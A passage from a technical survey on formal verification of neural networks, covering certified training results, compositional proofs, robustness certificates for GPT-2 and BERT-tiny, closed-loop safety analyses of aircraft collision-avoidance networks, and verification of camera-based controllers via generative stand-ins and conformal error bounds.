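A larger α pushes the network towards weights for which even simple intervals stay narrow, but it also restricts what the network can learn, which usually lowers accuracy. (This α is unrelated to the one in α,β-CROWN.) In the table below, "proved robust" is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness.

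| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

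Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Those trained to be robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255, which a person would barely notice, classify only 57% correctly, and the verifier can prove robustness for only about a third of the images. An error rate this high would rule out most safety-critical uses, however strong the proofs.

The verifier left fewer properties undecided for the networks trained for the larger input change, 8/255, although a wider region normally makes a proof harder. A likely reason is that training for 8/255 puts more weight on the interval bounds, which produces a simpler network, and this can more than offset the difficulty of the wider region.

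At 2/255, the verifier leaves too many properties undecided to show which network is more robust. Depending on how many of those properties are true, the wide network is robust on 60.3% to 74.6% of images and the standard one on 66.0% to 72.6%. Kaulen concludes that verification time is becoming a bottleneck for this kind of training, because an improvement is of little use if nobody can verify it.

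### Proving the parts separately

Compositional verification divides a finished network into parts and proves something about each. The verifier cuts the network after some layer and chooses a set S of values for that layer. It then proves two statements:

1. Every allowed input leads to values inside S.
2. Every point in S leads to an acceptable output.

Together, the two proofs establish the property for the whole network. This approach is called assume-guarantee reasoning because the second proof assumes what the first guarantees. Hai Duong, David Shriver, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer have applied it to neural networks. Ladner and colleagues list their work among the publications behind NeuralSAT.

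Splitting a network in two can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. A network with 40 undecided ReLUs has up to 2^40 cases, or about a trillion, while two halves with 20 undecided ReLUs each have at most about two million in total.

The hard part is finding a suitable S. The earlier example, y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, never exceeds 0.5. If the verifier cuts this network after its two ReLUs, f1 and f2, the simplest S is the box in which f1 lies between 0 and 1 and f2 between 0 and 0.5. The first statement is easy to prove, but the second fails because the box contains the point f1 = 1, f2 = 0, where y is 1. Adding the condition f1 − f2 ≤ 0.5 to S makes the second statement obvious, but proving the first is now as hard as the original problem. Cutting a network helps only when a fairly simple set describes the values at the cut well enough. A loose S also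 leaves more ReLUs undecided in the second part, which reduces the saving.

### Language models

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, covers a small network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network then classifies, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. Each property covers a box around the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 properties, but their proofs apply only to the classifier, not to the language model. A new rewording may also produce numbers outside the box, where the proofs do not apply.

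*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) issues certificates for the whole of two language models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and BERT-tiny (4.4 million). A certificate for GPT-2 states that the predicted next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. These changes need not correspond to any change in the wording.

These certificates are weaker than the proofs in the competition. The method estimates how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input, then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, random sampling and attacks revealed false certificates. With a factor of 2, they revealed none in 450 tests (150 inputs at three sizes of change), but the share of inputs certified at a change of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. The researchers chose the factor using these same tests, so they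 are not independent evidence that it is large enough. Even with 150 fresh random inputs, the zero-failure bound would show only that fewer than 2% of inputs lead to a false certificate that such a search can detect.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes, to language models. CORA's bounds are sound but incomplete. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is thousands of times smaller than the largest current language models.

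## Does a proof about the network show that aircraft will not collide?

A proof about the network alone does not show that aircraft will avoid collisions, because every proof described so far is open loop, meaning it covers a single run. A collision avoidance system runs its networks once a second for a minute or more, and each advisory changes the aircraft's course and so the inputs to the next run. In this closed loop, a network can satisfy a sensible rule on every run and still fail to prevent a collision. Property φ3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches head-on. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right would satisfy φ3 every second while the ownship flew almost straight at the intruder.

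Closed-loop studies check for near mid-air collisions (near-collisions below), in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, whether or not they touch.

### How errors accumulate over time

A verifier can follow the closed loop by computing a reachable set for each second of the encounter. It starts with all the states in which an encounter can begin, works out which advisories the networks can issue there, and computes where the aircraft can be one second later. As with the layers of a network, it has to enclose each set in a simple shape, which adds states the aircraft cannot reach. The next step starts from this larger set, so the errors accumulate.

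Suppose a verifier divides altitude into cells 100 feet high, and an aircraft that starts somewhere between 0 and 100 feet climbs 50 feet per second. After one second it is between 50 and 150 feet. This range touches two cells, so the verifier records both, or 0 to 200 feet. After two seconds it records 0 to 300 feet, although the true range is 100 to 200. After ten seconds the true range is 500 to 600 feet and the recorded one is 0 to 1,100, so the verifier cannot rule out that the aircraft is still at its starting altitude. With cells 20 feet high, the recorded range after ten seconds is 400 to 700 feet. Smaller cells reduce the error, but the verifier needs more of them, and each additional variable multiplies the number required.

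Another difficulty is that the network may advise left in one part of the set and right in another, and the verifier must then follow both. With one of five advisories given each second, there are 5^60 possible sequences over 60 seconds, or about 10^42, so the verifier has to merge sets or rule out most of the sequences.

### Requiring every advisory to leave a way out

A verifier does not have to follow the aircraft through time if it checks a property of a single run of the network that is strong enough to imply safety for the whole encounter. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues tried this in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They used VerticalCAS, a public example system that they modelled on an early version of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant for large piloted aircraft. VerticalCAS has nine advisories, such as "do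 not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and one network for each previous advisory. Each network has 270 ReLUs and takes as inputs the intruder's relative altitude, the two aircraft's climb rates and the time until they lose horizontal separation.

An advisory is safe if the ownship avoids a near-collision by following it for the rest of the encounter. Suppose the ownship is flying level and the system advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards by at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². The ownship then reaches the required rate within 3.1 seconds and is at least 211 feet higher after ten. If a level-flying intruder arrives at that moment, no more than 111 feet above the ownship's original altitude, the ownship will pass at least 100 feet above it, so the advisory is safe.

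This definition is too strict, because the system can change its advisory a second later. Julian and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition. An advisory is "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second in any permitted way, the strongest available climb or descent would still prevent a near-collision. If the networks issue a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an encounter that begins with one available will always have one available. This reduces safety over time to a property of single network runs, which Reluplex can check.

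The proof failed because Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries (9.4%). In about two thirds of these, the network issued "clear of conflict" when that was no longer safeable. Some counterexamples were plainly bad advice shortly before a collision. Others arose because the requirement was too strict. In some states, only a climb is safeable just above a certain point and only a descent just below it. The network would have to switch between the two at exactly that point, but a network that only approximates a table will always be slightly off. A counterexample of this kind shows that a single advisory might leave no way to avoid a collision, but it does not show that an encounter would ever reach that state.

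Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, made this approach work for some of the networks. Differential dynamic logic is a formal system for proofs about machines that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They first prove that a control envelope, which lists the permitted actions in each state, keeps the system safe indefinitely. For a car following another, the envelope might permit acceleration only while the car could still brake in time. They then verify that the network always chooses a permitted action.

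Mitsch, Platzer and others had proved such an envelope for the vertical advisories of ACAS X. Its conditions contain curves, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues enclosed the curves between straight lines and then checked any apparent counterexamples against the exact conditions. They examined eight VerticalCAS networks for intruders in level flight. Two satisfied the envelope, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the system told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

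The two proofs have no time limit and apply to the networks themselves, but they leave out "clear of conflict", the advisory behind most of the failures Julian and colleagues found. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks too.

### Following the aircraft forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, follow the aircraft through time instead. Their method has four steps:

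1. Divide the possible states into cells.
2. For each cell, use an existing network verifier to find every advisory that the networks can issue anywhere in it. Assume that the system may issue any of these advisories at any point of the cell.
3. For each advisory, compute bounds on where the aircraft can be one second later, and mark every cell that these bounds touch as reachable.
4. Repeat until a near-collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

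If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near-collision, the system is safe for all time, because each further second leads only to cells already in the set. If a near-collision becomes reachable, the result is inconclusive, because the counterexample may be one that the real system cannot produce.

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer trained smaller networks with 125 ReLUs and assumed that the intruder flies level. Running the network verifier on 653,600 cells took 5.5 CPU-hours. They proved that the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation, and the reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later.

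The proof assumes limits on how the pilot responds. The networks approximate a table computed from a probabilistic model, in which extreme responses are possible but unlikely. Reachability analysis includes every possible response, however improbable, so Julian and Kochenderfer had to use narrower limits. In VerticalCAS, "clear of conflict" lets the pilot accelerate by up to 10.7 ft/s² upwards or downwards, but the proof began with a limit of 3 ft/s². When they widened all the acceleration limits by 5 ft/s², the proof still held, although the proved separation fell to 101 feet, and it failed when they widened the limits by 6 ft/s².

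Julian and Kochenderfer also considered a pilot who may take up to three seconds to respond. Near-collisions then became reachable because the system kept reversing its advice. For example, if the intruder is slightly above the ownship, the system may advise a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The ownship rises past the intruder, the system advises a climb, and the pilot begins the descent advised earlier. The proof succeeded again when they added a rule that blocks a second reversal.

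Real pilots can differ from the model in larger ways. TCAS logic assumes a five-second pilot response. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed air traffic control instead of their TCAS advisory.

HorizontalCAS, their second example system, issues turn advisories like those of ACAS Xu. It has 40 networks with 125 ReLUs each. Even with these small networks, the analysis required 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 CPU-hours. It proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, under much narrower conditions than those for which ACAS Xu was designed:

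- The ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. With equal speeds, the proof failed.
- The intruder flies straight, and the ownship turns at exactly the assumed rate. Even a slight relaxation made a near-collision reachable. After retraining, the networks tolerated a variation of 0.2 degrees per second, but they issued more alerts.
- The sensors are perfect. With position errors of up to 5%, many cells allowed both strong left and strong right, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals.

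Julian and Kochenderfer changed the networks' inputs from distance and angle to x and y coordinates because turning motion gave looser bounds with the original inputs. Covering the full speed ranges of ACAS Xu in steps of 100 feet per second would multiply the number of cells by 132 and take about 30,000 CPU-hours, assuming the same computing time per cell.

### Working backwards from a near-collision

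Bak and Tran analysed the original ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. Their assumptions favour the system: the sensors are perfect, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the ownship flies straight. A failure under these conditions is therefore strong evidence against the networks, stronger than a proof of safety would be in their favour.

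Their method rounds the state of the encounter to a grid before a network runs, so it does not need to bound the networks' outputs. On the coarsest grid, positions fall into squares 500 feet wide, speeds into ranges of 100 feet per second and headings into ranges of 1.5 degrees. The network receives the same input for every state in a cell, so one run gives its advisory for the whole cell, whatever the network's size or architecture.

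The search starts from the near-collisions and traces them back to their possible beginnings. On the coarsest grid, 1,267,200 sets cover all the near-collisions, with every combination of speeds, headings and last advisory. For each set, the algorithm does the following:

1. Move the set back by one second, assuming its last advisory. At a fixed turn rate, the motion is linear in the positions and velocities, so a matrix can reverse it exactly.
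2. List the grid cells that the earlier set touches. Run the networks on each cell and keep the cells in which they issue the advisory assumed in step 1.
3. If no cells remain, no encounter could have ended this way. If a remaining cell lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, the path is complete. Otherwise, repeat the steps from the remaining cells.

For example, the earlier set may touch nine cells, but the networks may issue the required advisory in only eight of them. The search drops the ninth cell and continues from the other eight. A forward search would have to start from every possible encounter, most of which end harmlessly.

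A complete path shows only that the rounded system can fail. Bak and Tran therefore take a starting point from that path and replay the encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft come too close again, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise, the algorithm halves one of the grid sizes and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends either with a proof for a rounded system or with a genuine counterexample.

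### The near-collisions in the original system

The search ran on a server with 128 virtual processors and usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also occurred with the original networks. The table shows four such near-collisions, including two from later searches over restricted speeds.

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear |
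| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The system turns the ownship back into the intruder's path |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The system keeps turning the ownship right until the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory jumps from weak left to strong right before the near-collision |

In the second case, the intruder approaches from behind. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight on. When the intruder was about 54,500 feet away, the system advised a weak right turn. It kept advising right turns for the remaining 54 seconds, and the aircraft ended up 254 feet apart.

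The other cases point to faults that engineers could repair. For the first, Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. In the fourth, the advisory changes just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, when the angle θ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Because the network receives the angle as a plain number, it gets two very different inputs for almost the same situation, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause of the failure.

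Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour). They proved the rounded system safe using position squares of 250 feet and speed ranges of 50 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Airliners cruise below these speeds, so the proof has little relevance to ordinary flight. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system failed, and a finer grid led to the third case in the table.

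### What a proof about the rounded system covers

On the 250-foot grid, the ownship can be up to 125 feet from the centre of its cell in each direction. Suppose the original network advises a weak left turn in one half of a cell and a weak right turn in the other. The rounded system issues the same advisory throughout the cell, so the proof covers only one of the two turns. In the original system, the aircraft may make the other turn and reach different cells, where later advisories may also differ. A finer grid makes these disagreements rarer but does not eliminate them. Bak and Tran point out that the original system may be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe, and Teuber and colleagues describe the rounded system as a "surrogate".

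Engineers could close this gap by installing the same rounding step on the aircraft, so that the proof would apply to the controller in use. That controller would behave like a lookup table, but the network would compute the entries, so nobody would have to store them. On the 250-foot grid, the table would have about 23 billion entries for each of the 45 networks. The backward search runs the network only on the relevant cells. Bak and Tran say that rounding usually causes a small loss in the controller's performance.

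Even with the rounding installed, the proof would depend on the model of how the aircraft move. The proof also checks the distance between them only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets.

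Rounding also greatly reduces computation. At the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer used for HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds, or about two CPU-hours across their server's virtual processors. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof took 227 CPU-hours, although Bak and Tran's networks were more than twice as large. However, the slower proof applies to networks without rounding and allows for every advisory possible within a cell, including "clear of conflict".

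### Why random simulation found so few failures

Bak and Tran compared their search with random simulation under the same ideal assumptions. They ran 100 batches of simulations for aircraft at the same altitude and 100 for aircraft whose vertical separation was changing. Each batch contained 1.5 million encounters, the number Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen had used to evaluate the original compression, with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range.

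| | Same altitude | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average near-collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated near-collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When the aircraft were at the same altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a near-collision. When their vertical separation was changing, about one in 21 million did, because the aircraft also had to reach the same altitude at the wrong moment. More than 90% of test batches drawn from these changing-altitude encounters would be expected to contain no failures. For such a batch, the zero-failure bound correctly implies that fewer than two encounters in a million end in a near-collision, even though the system still has the faults.

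The simulated failures were also concentrated in one kind of encounter. At the same altitude, the ownship in these failures averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998, and no failure in 150 million runs had an intruder slower than 928. The backward search found a failure with an intruder at 390. An engineer who relied on the simulations might conclude that only very fast intruders are dangerous.

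In the original simulations, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen drew encounters from models of real air traffic and included sensor noise. About one encounter in 10,000 ended in a near-collision. This rate estimates how often near-collisions would occur in service, but it does not separate those caused by the networks from those that noise or a manoeuvring intruder made unavoidable. Bak and Tran removed the noise and the manoeuvres and showed that the networks themselves cause some near-collisions.

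### Does a collision avoidance system have to prevent every collision?

Aviation engineers do not normally require proof that aircraft will not collide. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe collision avoidance as the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. They cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 if both carry it and follow its advisories. A system that sometimes fails can still be well worth having if it reduces risk this much.

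No system could prevent every collision. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that an intruder that can manoeuvre as well as the ownship can chase it into a near-collision. The designers of ACAS X also balanced safety against unnecessary alerts, because pilots stop trusting a system that warns them too often. When no manoeuvre can prevent the collision, the optimised logic may issue no advisory. A property that required safety in every state would therefore fail however good the networks were.

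This is a good defence of judging the whole system by the risk that remains, but that measure can hide collisions the system causes. Suppose that 1,000 encounters would end in a near-collision without the system. If it prevents 900 of these and causes 25 new ones, 125 remain. The risk has fallen by a factor of 8, but that figure alone does not reveal the 25 new near-collisions. Bak and Tran make this objection about the second case in their table, in which the aircraft would have passed safely without the system.

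How much such a case matters depends on how often it occurs. An unmanned aircraft flying at 78 miles per hour will rarely meet one flying at 750, so this failure may add almost nothing to the overall risk. But that estimate depends on a model of air traffic. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, the models used for ACAS X were based on nine months of radar tracks over the continental United States, but there may be too little data for new types of aircraft, so engineers must rely on expert judgement. A fault that is rare today may also become more common when traffic changes. Closed-loop verification finds such faults without an estimate of how common they are, so engineers can repair them before relying on an estimate of the remaining risk.

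### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Ladner and colleagues still use ACAS Xu as an open-loop benchmark in the main verification competition. A separate annual event, ARCH-COMP, covers networks that control moving systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest results, from four tools on 12 benchmarks. The tools could settle almost the same problems as in 2025, although one tool had become considerably faster.

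The aircraft benchmark, a version of VerticalCAS with 100 ReLUs per network, covers a very small part of an encounter. The intruder starts between 129 and 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at one of four rates. The tools have to show that the altitude difference stays above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. After those ten seconds, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so a violation is not yet a near-collision.

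The property is meant to hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose. Most steps allow three choices, which gives up to 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. The three tools that attempted the benchmark instead followed a fixed rule, taking either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the ownship closest to the intruder.

| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
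|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

The violations settle the question for the three faster descents, but the two proofs for the slowest descent do not cover everything a pilot might do. Always accelerating towards the intruder may not be the worst choice over ten seconds, because a different choice early on could lead the networks to issue a worse advisory later.

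Accumulated error remains the main obstacle on several other benchmarks. In one, a network controls a spacecraft as it approaches another for docking, and the tools have to prove that it obeys a speed limit for 40 seconds. Simulations suggest that the controller works, but the reachable set computed by the tool CORA grows too large to be useful, and no tool has settled the problem. Another network balances a pole on a cart and runs every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original width.

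Training can also make verification faster. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. Sasaki and colleagues note that all the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs.

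## What can be proved when the network reads camera images or plans a whole path?

The ACAS Xu networks receive five physical quantities, so an engineer can state a property as limits on distance, angle and speed. A network that reads camera images receives pixel values, and nobody can write limits on pixel values that describe every image of a runway and nothing else. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", which is not mathematically precise because the image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road. Local robustness avoids the problem by considering only slight changes to each pixel of one picture, but these changes do not include new skid marks or a change from sunny to overcast weather.

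### A generator in place of the camera

One solution is to train a second network to draw the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a system that steers a taxiing aircraft. A camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B films the runway while the aircraft moves at 5 metres per second. Software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these 128 values, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and the angle between its heading and the runway, θ. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle:

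φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with p in metres and the angles in degrees. If the aircraft is 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the formula steers it back by about 1.5 degrees.

Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which draws images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. This generator takes p and θ as inputs, plus two latent variables that account for differences between pictures taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They trained the GAN on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway, all from the flight simulator X-Plane 11.

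Feeding the generator's output into the steering network gives one larger network with four inputs instead of 128. A verifier can now check whether the steering angle stays within given limits for every p and θ in a given range and every value of the latent variables.

The generator also had to be simple enough to verify. Katz, Corso and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator, then trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 nodes to imitate it. They rejected another ReLU generator, trained directly against the discriminator, because it drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes.

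### What the taxiing proof covers

The rest of the proof is cell-by-cell reachability analysis, as for collision avoidance. Katz, Corso and colleagues used 128 by 128 cells, each 17 centimetres by about half a degree, and found the smallest and largest steering angle in each with DeepZ and branch and bound. They proved two results for the images the generator can draw:

- An aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves it.
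- An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, is near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The second result does not imply the first. Its starting states include aircraft at the edge of the runway pointing outwards, which must leave the runway before they can return.

These bounds were looser than necessary because the method combined every steering angle possible in a cell with every position in it, although an aircraft further to the left steers further to the right. Cai and colleagues kept this link between position and steering by using star sets. They also joined two control steps into one network, so they rounded the result to whole cells less often. When the reachable set stopped changing, it covered 661 cells with the older method and 240 with theirs.

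### Do the generated images cover the real ones?

The proofs apply to a real aircraft only if the generator can produce the images that the aircraft's camera captures. To test this, Katz, Corso and colleagues took each training image and computed the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same p and θ. They used Euclidean distance, where changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. For the generator they chose, the worst match differed from its training image only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

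This is weak evidence of coverage, for three reasons. The test used the generator's training images, so it does not measure how well the generator covers new ones. All the images came from a simulator and one stretch of runway. The steering network might also respond differently to the real image than to its nearest generated neighbour, even when the two match closely. A robustness proof around every generated image could solve this third problem, and Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest combining their method with pixel noise in future work.

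They also narrowed the set of images after seeing their first results. The generator often drew flawed images when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they cut the range of both latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible combinations. They report that this did not significantly worsen the match with the training images, but the set of images covered by the proof still depends partly on judgement.

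In another respect, the proof covers more cases than it needs to. The real view changes gradually, but the proof allows the latent variables to take any value at every step, as if the centreline dashes could appear and disappear at random.

### Why faster control is harder to verify

Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller acts 20 times a second. They divided the states into 10,000 cells, each spanning 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed.

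Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they verified one control step at a time, because rounding to whole cells adds error at every step, as it does with altitude in collision avoidance. A car 60 metres from the stopped vehicle and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second advances at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but the verifier can extend the reachable set by a whole cell. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the reachable set reaches the stopped vehicle, although the car has moved at most 1.5 metres. When they combined three steps before each rounding, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 others, and 3,868 remained undecided.

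Slowing the controller to five actions a second made it easier to verify, cutting the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 3.5%. But the car also braked slightly less well, and the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 4.4%.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, went to the opposite extreme and let the taxiing controller act continuously, so that there are no separate steps to count. For each cell, their method does the following:

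1. Simulate random trajectories from the cell over a short time, and draw a somewhat larger box around them.
2. Fit a linear formula to the network's steering angles in this box, with a margin for the difference between the formula and the network.
3. Use a conventional reachability tool to compute the aircraft's motion under the formula, allowing any error within the margin.
4. If the aircraft can leave the box during this time, enlarge the box and repeat.

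The result is valid only if the margin really covers the network's output throughout the box. A verifier has to prove, for every input x, that

Ax + b + lower margin ≤ network output ≤ Ax + b + upper margin,

where A and b are the coefficients of the linear formula.

These queries became the LinearizeNN benchmark in the annual verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that the network has 203,000 parameters and that the competition's specification language could not compare an output with a formula in the inputs. The designers therefore added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, and a linear layer that evaluates the formula there. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version of the language that supports linear arithmetic, which should make this workaround unnecessary. The one counterexample in the 2025 competition means that the margin was too small in that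 box, so a proof that relied on that margin would be invalid.

### Better stand-ins for the camera

In a GAN, a latent variable usually has no physical meaning, so a proof that covers values from −0.8 to 0.8 does not correspond to a known range of weather or lighting. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead used generators whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting. They recorded these quantities with each simulated image and trained the generators to reproduce the image from them.

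They tested their generators on images kept out of training, measuring structural similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. On the taxiing images, their largest generator scored 0.904, compared with 0.849 for the one that Katz, Corso and colleagues verified. The difference was greater for the braking car, where the older generators scored 0.449 in grey and 0.489 in colour, and the new ones scored 0.713 and 0.823 with far fewer parameters.

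Akinwande and colleagues also improved the verifier, mainly by working backwards from collisions as well as forwards from the starting states. The table shows results for the 10,000 cells of the braking problem.

| Camera stand-in | Verifier | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
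| Colour generator with physical latents | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The complete result in the second row is for the generator that scored 0.449. According to Akinwande and colleagues, such GANs reproduce the average brightness of the scene but lose its structure, so the analysis settles every cell for a poor model of the camera. The third row uses a much better model, but the verifier had not yet analysed most of its undecided cells.

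The colour result also required a simpler perception network. The original network uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, and estimates distances with an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the simpler one. In about ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with the original.

A verifier can check some properties of the generator. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the two distances roughly agree. In each counterexample that α,β-CROWN found in 2026, either the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second network misjudged the distance. Even if all the properties held, they would show that the pictures are consistent, but not that the pictures include everything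 a camera might see. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

### Bounding the perception error instead

Another approach leaves the images out of the proof and bounds only the error in the network's estimate of the state. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, obtain this bound from sample runs. The error often depends on where the vehicle is. A racing car, for instance, may judge its position well on a straight and badly near a corner. One bound for the whole track would have to allow for the corner everywhere, so they compute a separate bound for each part of the state space:

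1. Record complete runs of the system, with the true state and the network's estimate at every step.
2. Divide the state space into regions, and divide the accepted probability of failure among them. With 5% in total, one region might get 1% and two others 2% each.
3. For each run, find the largest error that occurred while the vehicle was in each region.
4. Apply conformal prediction to these largest errors to get a bound for each region.
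5. Compute the reachable set with a conventional tool. At every step, allow any error up to the bound for the vehicle's current region.

Using only the largest error from each run avoids treating related errors as independent. The failure probabilities of the regions add up to at most 5%, so a new run stays inside the computed sets at every step with a probability of at least 95%.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two systems. The first is Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. In their version, a network reads the car's position from images of 400 by 600 pixels. The second is a tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser distance measurements. They recorded 4,000 runs of each system and kept half for testing. They compared the method with an earlier one that sets a separate bound for each time step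 instead of each region.

| System | Error bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | By time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Mountain Car | By state, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Racing car | By time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |
| Racing car | By state, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |

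On Mountain Car, the reachable sets shrank by 21%, but verification took five times as long because a set that crosses a boundary between regions splits into branches. With only two or three regions, the new method did worse than the best version of the old one. On the racing car, the sets were almost the same size, and the proved distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres.

The 95% holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, with the same controller, range of starting states and causes of perception error. Geng and colleagues simulated a change in conditions by blurring the Mountain Car images for a network trained without blurred images. But they also blurred the images in the runs used to compute the bounds, so the test does not show what happens when conditions change after the bounds are set.

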